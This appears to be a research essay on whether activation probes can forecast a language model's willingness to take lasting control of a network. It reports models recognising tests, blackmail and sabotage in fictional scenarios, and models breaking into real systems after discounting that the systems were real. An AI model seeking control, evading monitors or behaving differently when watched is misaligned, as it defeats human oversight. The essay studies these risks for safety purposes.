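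The two explanations lead to different forecasts. Suppose a probe scores administrator rights at −3 and summarising a report at 0 in an empty conversation. Forty messages later, with the assistant playing the network's guardian, the rights score +2 and the summary still scores 0. If the probe has failed, the +2 is meaningless and the assistant may well still choose the summary, so researchers need a new probe for this setting. If the evaluation has changed, the −3 no longer applies and the assistant will probably take the rights. Researchers then have to take the reading in the setting where the offer will be made, and repeat it as the conversation continues.

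To distinguish these cases, researchers could look for harmless options whose scores also reversed, such as the title of guardian over an empty machine, and offer them in the same conversation. If the assistant's choices reverse too, the probe is tracking a real change. Ordinary tasks wouldn't work for this test because their scores may never have changed.

Steering also needs to be checked in different contexts, because it can work after one long conversation and fail after another. In a separate experiment, Lampinen and colleagues found a direction in Gemma's activations, just before the answer, that could be used to push the model towards "yes" in an empty conversation. The same push still worked after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakra conversation it made Gemma answer "no" more often.

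### From a description to an offer

Describing an option to a model differs from offering it, even when the rest of the conversation stays the same. A researcher can ask a model for its principles, describe a detailed dilemma, make the model carry out whatever it picks, or let its choice affect the outside world. Many studies of "revealed" preferences go no further than describing a dilemma.

*Alignment Revisited* (2025) counts a model's general principles as stated preferences and its decisions in concrete scenarios as revealed ones. Wang and colleagues object to this, citing a comparison in which experimenters asked a model whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then told it that it controlled a trolley heading for five people. The model had no reason to believe this, so both answers concern a hypothetical case.

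Moving from principles to dilemmas changes the results a lot. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) ranked 16 values twice for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, once by asking each model to choose between pairs of values and once by its decisions in risky scenarios. The rank correlation was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. With so few values, neither figure is clearly different from zero, so the models' stated preferences were almost no help in predicting their decisions. The decisions were also more consistent than the stated preferences. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude scored 0.762 for its decisions across contexts and 0.550 for its stated preferences across wordings.

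Part of the mismatch comes from the question format. Mahajan and colleagues cite Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) for the concern that a forced choice between two answers mixes real preferences with artefacts of the format. When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers, these made up 48 to 100 per cent of answers to the abstract questions, depending on the model. Putting each model's stated ranking into its instructions before the dilemmas rarely brought its decisions closer to that ranking, and consistently moved the Claude models' decisions further away.

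A probe fitted to stated preferences can therefore predict those statements accurately but actions badly. But a model can also act unexpectedly without any change in its values. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) compared models' answers on 15 standard preference tests with their play in three games about shared resources and risks. They prompted the models with 24 profiles, including an environmentally minded one. Preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict play, while models of behaviour fitted to one game had some predictive value in the others.

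Abels and colleagues jointly estimate what a player values and how it turns those values into moves. One of their parameters, δ, is the weight a player gives to later consequences. Suppose a player who holds back from a shared resource loses 1 point now and gains 3 later. Holding back is worth −1 + 3 = 2 to a player with δ = 1, but −1 + 0.6 = −0.4 to a player with δ = 0.2, so the two make opposite moves even though they value the outcomes identically. Other parameters cover planning only one step ahead, repeating the previous move and choosing at random. Much of the benefit of controlling a network would also come later, so a researcher who perfectly read the value the assistant gives each outcome would still need to know how far ahead it plans.

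Zhou and Ackerman found that plainly harmful outcomes lowered the quality of models' work, although the models' own rankings of outcomes had no effect on it. When winning a competition would fund a harmful cause, judges preferred the resulting work in only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work for a competition that funded nothing. For grant abstracts, the figure was 29.9 per cent. These figures exclude outright refusals. The models may react to recognisable harm, which developers train them to avoid, rather than to the finer differences that a utility score measures. That would offer some reassurance about lasting control only if the model classed it as harmful rather than as a sensible way to finish the job.

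### When the model recognises the test

A model that can tell a test from a real offer may value the two differently. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0 per cent on Anthropic's existing alignment tests. But the model had also become much better at noticing that it was being tested, according to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the same work, so the result was poor evidence of how it would behave in real situations.

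Wang and colleagues think this problem affects their experiments less than most. Their models had to work on whatever they chose, so the choice had consequences for them even in a test, and it was far from obvious which choice the testers would approve of. That is a good defence for a choice between sorting a shorter and a longer list of words, but not for one involving lasting control of a network, where any model that suspects a test will know the approved answer.

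If an assistant can recognise tests, a probe's reading in the laboratory may not hold for a real offer. Suppose an assistant values administrator rights at 5 if the offer is real and at −2 if it is a test, because accepting in a test would count against it, and that it weighs the two cases by their probabilities. If it is 90 per cent sure that a laboratory offer is a test, it values the rights at 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.3. If it is only 20 per cent sure that a real offer is a test, it values them at 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 2 = 3.6. A perfect probe would give −1.3 in the laboratory, even though the assistant would take the rights in the real case.

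Models can also mistake a real situation for a simulated one. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, mentions cyber exploits by Claude and other systems against real people and systems. In four incidents that Anthropic examined in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration gave the models access to the internet. The models broke into real systems, and Anthropic concluded that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A reading taken in a simulation might have predicted those actions quite well, because the models were still acting as if they were in one.

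The forecast depends on whether the network represents the offer as real, and researchers can't rely on the model's written reasoning to show this. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Examining activations may help researchers find out. In an audit before Sonnet 4.5's release, Lindsey's team steered the model against recognising tests. Researchers could do the same while reading a preference probe, and check whether the score for a dangerous option rises.

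Telling a model that it is being tested may change what a probe finds. Lampinen and colleagues added an exchange to the end of the chakra conversation in which the user says that the model has been undergoing evaluation and asks it to review its answers. The scripted reply criticises those answers. The margin for questions about chakras then moved a long way back towards the truth, though it didn't fully recover. Because the exchange included both the mention of an evaluation and the self-criticism, the self-criticism alone may have caused this change.

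### Do trained values reach new settings?

A change of setting would matter less if training gave a model values that applied everywhere, but the evidence that it does is mixed. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. But in *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that some training carries over surprisingly far.

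Kutasov and colleagues studied fictional situations in which an AI agent can reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of such examples brought it to about 1 per cent. However, training on these situations did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader automated audit.

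In another set of examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant has no temptation to resist. This set worked just as well on the temptations and did best in the audit, though it was 28 times smaller than the largest set of temptations. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate was 19 per cent when the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave.

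Other methods have also carried over to situations they weren't developed on. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that wasn't used to develop them, in longer conversations and on larger models.

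These results are compatible with Lindsey's assessment. Kutasov and colleagues' most obvious method generalized poorly, and the better ones took many attempts to find. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, which are easier to make progress on than failures nobody has thought of. Kutasov and colleagues also say they can't rule out situations in which Claude would still take harmful action on its own.

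The team also found that Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. They attribute this to the model drifting from the character it was trained to play and falling back on what its original training text, including science fiction, led it to expect of an AI. Even Claude Opus 4.5 gave somewhat different answers when asked what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think. A preference probe fitted to the default assistant could fail in the same situations, and an agent working inside a company's systems may well have another name and a long list of instructions.

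A probe fitted to choices in chat may also fail once the model has tools. Kutasov and colleagues attribute much of the earlier Claude 4 models' misbehaviour to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools, which was enough for chat but not for agents. Gilg and colleagues' 6,000 tasks were likewise things a user might type into a chat, whereas the option to control a network would come to an agent with tools. Kutasov and colleagues measured only behaviour, so their study doesn't show whether a probe fitted to a model's choices in chat would still predict its choices as an agent.

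## What would a successful reading establish?

Suppose a preference probe passed every check described so far and gave a low score to lasting control of a computer network. Researchers might then say they had read how the assistant values that option. That claim could mean at least five things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What it says | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The network's activations contain information about value | A probe predicts choices among options outside its fit, and does so better than a good description of those options |
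| Use | The network relies on that information when it chooses | Changing the information changes the choice as expected |
| Evaluation | The reading predicts how the network will evaluate a new option once someone describes it | Forecasts made before the network compares the new option with anything, then checked against its answers |
| Behaviour | The reading predicts what the network will do when someone really offers the option | Forecasts checked against offers that have consequences |
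| Prior preference | The network already had a preference about the option | All of the above, plus an account of what a preference is |

Each claim can be true while the next is false. For example, a network might always choose the shorter task and also represent how many commas each task contains. Longer tasks have more commas, so a probe for the comma count would predict the network's choices well, even though the network doesn't use the count to choose. The preference vector in Qwen, which predicted choices but couldn't steer them, may be a real case of a representation that is present but not used.

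A network can also use a signal that fails on new options. Suppose Gemma had a separate mechanism that rejected anything involving another person's password, whatever the preference vector indicated. Steering would work perfectly on tasks without passwords, but the forecast for the first option that involved another person's password would be wrong.

An agent's behaviour can also differ from what its value estimates suggest. In CoinRun, one agent's critic assigned high value to a wall, but the agent ran straight through it. A researcher who predicted the critic's estimate exactly and inferred the agent's behaviour from it would have been wrong.

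A prediction of someone's behaviour can be correct even if they had no preference beforehand. A shopkeeper may know that most customers choosing between two unfamiliar jams will take the one at eye level. That forecast is right even though the customers had no preference between the jams before they came in.

The stronger claims don't always include the weaker ones. A text encoder predicted a good share of Gemma's choices, even though Gemma doesn't use any part of that encoder.

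### When a representation counts as evaluative

The claims about presence and use both mention "information about value", which needs a definition. The philosopher Patrick Butlin, one of the team behind the preference vector, offers part of one in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, where he asks what a state must do to represent something as good or bad. On the input side, it must track some property connected with the thing's being good or bad. On the output side, it must motivate an action that implies a stance towards that thing, such as continuing an activity, pursuing a situation or backing away from a cobra.

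The output condition excludes representations that affect behaviour without evaluating anything. If past conditioning makes you turn left whenever you reach a certain junction, your representation of the junction causes an action, but turning left is neither for nor against the junction. For the same reason, the condition would exclude a feature representing power that made a model write about politics.

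Some AI systems come closer. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, has a network that evaluates possible future positions, and these evaluations change the probability of moves that lead to them. Butlin contrasts this with a deep Q-network, which outputs a value for each available action. He thinks these outputs resemble feelings of motivation, because they come at the end of the evaluation and don't feed into further processing. He is writing about what makes an experience feel good or bad, not about desire as such, and he says the output condition still needs a fuller theory. His forthcoming chapter, "Desire in AI", weighs the arguments for and against attributing desires to AI systems, according to its abstract on PhilPeople.

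Gilg and colleagues use three tests that fit this account fairly well. An evaluative representation should predict preferences, change when the model's evaluation of the same task changes, and alter choices when researchers steer along it. Gemma's preference vector passed all three. Qwen's has not passed the steering test, so by Butlin's output condition nobody has yet shown that it is evaluative. Even a representation that passes all three may not amount to a desire, and may conflict with one, as when a smoker wants a cigarette while judging it bad.

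### A glass nobody has struck

Some philosophers think of preferences as dispositions, like fragility. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody has struck it, and nothing in it represents its own breaking. *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing* (2024) holds that to value something is to be disposed to act and react in a characteristic pattern, rather than to store a representation of the thing as good.

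On this view, an assistant can already prefer summarising a report to receiving administrator rights that nobody has ever mentioned to it. Its weights, and the way it represents power and permanence, make it true that it would pick the summary if someone offered both, just as the glass's molecular structure makes it true that the glass would break if struck. The assistant has this preference whether the network stores the value or computes it on demand.

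The view has trouble with cases that the system could never face. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes a debate about this problem as it applies to people adding numbers. Simon Blackburn argued that dispositions cover more than the cases that actually occur. For example, a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass would be the same glass on Alpha Centauri, whereas a person could add sufficiently large numbers only with a brain the size of the universe, and we can't infer the person's current dispositions from how that imaginary creature would answer.

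Administrator rights are like the blow on Alpha Centauri, because the network can process a description of them without further training. An option whose value depends on a property the network can't represent is more like the enormous sum, because researchers would first have to train a new feature, and the preference they then found would belong to the retrained network. Training also turned Qwen into a sadist, but ordinary Qwen didn't already have the sadist's preferences.

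Prompts are harder to classify. Gemma's evil character runs on the same weights as the default assistant, so Gemma already has a disposition to favour harmful tasks when told to be evil. A dispositionalist can accept this and say that Gemma has many conditional preferences, but then we can't say what Gemma prefers without naming the conditions. Jared Warren, whose account of meaning the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, counts only what people stably do in normal situations, when they are clear-headed. The equivalent for a language model isn't obvious. An empty conversation with the default assistant is a convenient standard, but a real offer of control would probably come in quite different conditions.

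### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises a more radical doubt. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57 and you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant another function, "quus":

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum you have ever done fits both functions. If you meant quus, the answer that agrees with your past use is 5.

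Past choices can likewise fit more than one preference. An assistant that has always taken the more useful task may equally be following the rule "take the more useful option" or the rule "take the more useful option, unless one brings lasting control, in which case take that one".

This resembles the problem that tests on familiar options don't settle what a probe measures, but more data wouldn't answer the sceptic. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, the challenge is about what there is to know. The sceptic lets us cite any fact about your past behaviour or your mind, and asks which one makes it true that you meant plus.

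Knowing the mechanism is enough for forecasting. A neural network's weights, the text it receives and any random sampling determine whether it accepts the rights, whichever rule we say it follows. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) argues that inspecting a network's parameters cannot reveal the rule by which it applies a word, because that rule exists only in use. Even if this is right, someone guarding a computer network needs to know what the assistant will do, not which rule it follows.

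The claim about prior preference is more vulnerable to Kripke's argument about machines, which Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, reconstructs from a lecture Kripke gave in 1984. A multiplying machine has finite memory and will eventually break down, so its outputs can never match multiplication for all numbers. They fit "nultiplication" just as well, a function that gives the product for numbers below some enormous N and zero for the rest. We can't rule out nultiplication by saying that the machine would always give the product if it never malfunctioned. To malfunction is to fail to do what one is supposed to do, and we can't find out what a machine is supposed to do by examining it physically. It malfunctions only relative to a program, and somebody has to specify that program. We can ask a calculator's designers, but there would be nobody to ask about a machine that fell from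 the sky.

A trained network's developers know what they wanted, but they didn't write the rule it learned. Whether the CoinRun agent malfunctioned when it ran past the coin depends on whether we regard it as seeking coins or running to the right. Similarly, if an assistant that had always turned down power took over a computer network in the middle of a long job, researchers might trace every step of the computation and still disagree about whether the takeover expressed its preference or was a mistake in pursuing a different one.

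The philosopher David Lewis thought the sceptic could be answered. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, while quadding means doing something different, and nothing in the person amounts to an intention to do different things. Researchers can look for such a difference inside a network, for example a feature that becomes active only for lasting control and reverses the choice.

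Finding no such feature would be less reassuring than it sounds. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, report that models almost perfect at adding numbers of the lengths they trained on collapse on longer ones. Many of the six remedies they examined from the literature extended the range, but none removed the collapse. What these models learned just doesn't extend to long sums, and presumably they have no special component for getting those sums wrong. Kripke granted that quus is an "absolutely wild" hypothesis about a person, but something like it is quite ordinary in neural networks.

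### When the question makes the answer

Dispositionalists and Kripke's sceptic argue about what could fix a preference in advance. Some psychologists doubt, because of experimental evidence, that people always have a preference in advance. Slovic illustrates this view in *The Construction of Preference* with a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they "ain't nothing" until he calls them. Slovic thinks the evidence on human preferences supports the third umpire's view.

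Much of that evidence comes from gambles. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) paired safe bets with long shots of about the same average value. One safe bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, worth $3.95 on average. The matching long shot gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2, worth $3.94. In the experiment, 173 students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play and, about an hour later, gave the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

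When students had chosen the safe bet, they put a higher price on the long shot about 83 per cent of the time, and 127 of the 173 did so every time. They rated their preferences as just as strong when they reversed them as when they didn't, so they weren't indifferent. No money was at stake in that experiment, but when 14 students played for real winnings after long and careful instructions, the rate was still about 56 per cent. In a Las Vegas casino, where gamblers also took the bets seriously, it was 87 per cent for one typical pair.

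Lichtenstein and Slovic had predicted the reversals. They thought that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually not far enough, while people who choose have no such starting point. So both answers can be predicted correctly even if no single ranking underlies them. Likewise, if a probe predicted every choice a model made but a probe for prices ranked the options differently, the first probe's accuracy would not show that a single ranking underlay both the choices and the prices.

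One could reply that choices reflect the real preference and prices distort it, since most reversals come from people overpricing the long shot. But as Slovic points out, calling it "overpricing" doesn't show that the choice is the true preference. A better reply is that two later studies eliminated reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, though people may have formed a consistent preference in those markets that they hadn't had before.

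The word "constructed" is also too broad. *Values and preferences* argues that if it only means "sensitive to context", then preferences are always constructed. A dispositionalist can accept that, and can also accept a network that works out each value from scratch. It is harder to say that a preference existed beforehand if two equivalent questions produce opposite rankings. Researchers can check for this in a network by fitting one probe to its choices and another to how much it would give up for each option, such as the number of routine tasks it would do in exchange. If the two probes rank administrator rights differently, the network may have no single value for them to measure.

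### Low scores, high scores and safety

Developers have to decide what to do with a reading whether or not philosophers agree on what a preference is. Suppose they think there is a 10 per cent chance that an assistant would take lasting control of a network if it had a real opportunity. They believe the probe gives a low score to 90 per cent of assistants that would refuse and to 30 per cent of assistants that would accept. If this assistant gets a low score, the chance that it would accept is

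(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.03 / 0.84 ≈ 3.6 per cent.

If the probe couldn't detect dangerous options and gave low scores to 90 per cent of both groups, the chance would stay at 10 per cent. The probe's miss rate, the 30 per cent, is therefore the important number, but developers can't measure it on options they can't safely offer. They have to estimate it from harmless options and hope that the estimate carries over. Gilg and colleagues warn that it might not, because a deployed model could deceive while playing a character very different from any that researchers used to fit a deception probe.

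Scores are also only meaningful relative to other options. An assistant that scores administrator rights at −3 and a report summary at 0 would choose the summary, but it may still take the rights if the alternative is failing at an important job, which might score −5. If developers train a model until its score falls, the score also becomes much weaker evidence, because training may have changed what the probe detects without changing what the model would do.

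A low score can justify moderately more confidence in a model or help developers decide which of two models to examine first, but it isn't enough to justify removing access controls or human supervision.

A high score should worry developers, but it doesn't prove that the model intends to take control. To intend something, a system must at least decide to bring it about, not just favour it in a comparison. The preference vector gives higher scores to true statements than to false ones, but that doesn't mean Gemma intends to make them true. The score also depends on the character the model is playing. When Gilg and colleagues steered open-ended answers in the positive direction, the evil character seemed to become more evil and the contrarian more contrarian, but the default assistant became no more evil. The direction seems to represent the current character's approval rather than any particular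 aim. A model helping a novelist with a scene about a power-hungry villain might produce a high score for that reason alone.

A missed danger can be more harmful than a false alarm. Developers who act on a falsely high score delay a deployment or withhold some permissions, but if they trust a falsely low one, they may lose control of a network. It therefore makes sense to act on a high score even when it could not prove intent, by looking for signs of planning and offering the model harmless versions of the same option.

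### Withholding an option and then offering it

Much of this uncertainty comes from the lack of a direct test. Researchers could run one if they trained the systems themselves and controlled everything the systems encountered.

An experiment could train agents to run errands in a simulated building. During training, they can pick up tools, which they keep for good, and day passes, each of which opens at most three locked rooms and then expires. They never encounter a permanent pass. Such a pass is harmless in a simulator, but it combines access with permanence, as lasting control of a computer network does.

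1. Train several hundred agents with different random seeds and different errands, so that they are likely to disagree about permanent passes. If they all wanted one, a forecaster could be right every time by luck.
2. Find the features for access and permanence, and estimate how much each contributes to value, using familiar objects only.
3. Calculate a first forecast for each agent from those weights alone. Then show a frozen copy of the agent a permanent pass, record its activations without letting it act, and calculate a second.
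4. Publish both forecasts, along with rival forecasts based on the agents' past choices, their training histories and the output of an ordinary image encoder.
5. Put permanent passes in the building, let the agents choose between them and several familiar objects, and compare the results with the forecasts.

Rival forecasts are essential for judging whether looking inside the agents improves prediction. If half the agents take the pass, a forecast of 50 per cent for every agent has an average squared error of 0.25. Suppose a forecast made by looking inside the agents gives some an 80 per cent chance and the others 20 per cent, and is on the correct side of 50 per cent for four agents in five. Its error is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If a forecast from past choices also reaches 0.16, looking inside the agents has not improved on it.

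Researchers should also publish the feature strengths they expect the permanent pass to produce. Barman and colleagues recommend testing separately whether a model can form a general rule and whether it can apply that rule to new values. A similar separation would help here, since a forecast can fail because the agent represents the pass as less permanent than the researchers expected, or because it combines access and permanence in a way they hadn't allowed for.

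Variations on the experiment would test the other claims. Steering along the permanence feature, with the expected change published beforehand, would test whether the agent uses that feature. Offering the pass halfway through a long errand would test whether the forecast still holds in a different setting. A pass that opens 300 rooms would test the forecast on an out-of-range option. Some agents could also be required to give up familiar objects for the pass, to see whether the number they will give up is consistent with their choices.

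If the forecasts succeeded, a dispositionalist would say that the agents had preferences about permanent passes before they encountered one. A psychologist of Slovic's school would first want to see that the agents' choices agreed with the prices they put on the options. Kripke's sceptic would not be persuaded, because every choice the agents made would still fit more than one rule. The result would matter for safety because it would show that features can forecast real choices about a kind of option missing from training, at least in agents that don't know they are being tested.

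Language models might already have an idea of the withheld option from their training text, so they need their own version of the experiment, which would take much more work. Researchers would have to remove every mention of the option from that text, including paraphrases, and train a model from scratch on the rest. It would probably be easier to invent an option that no text describes, such as a right under the rules of a made-up institution, and explain those rules to the model only after fitting the weights.
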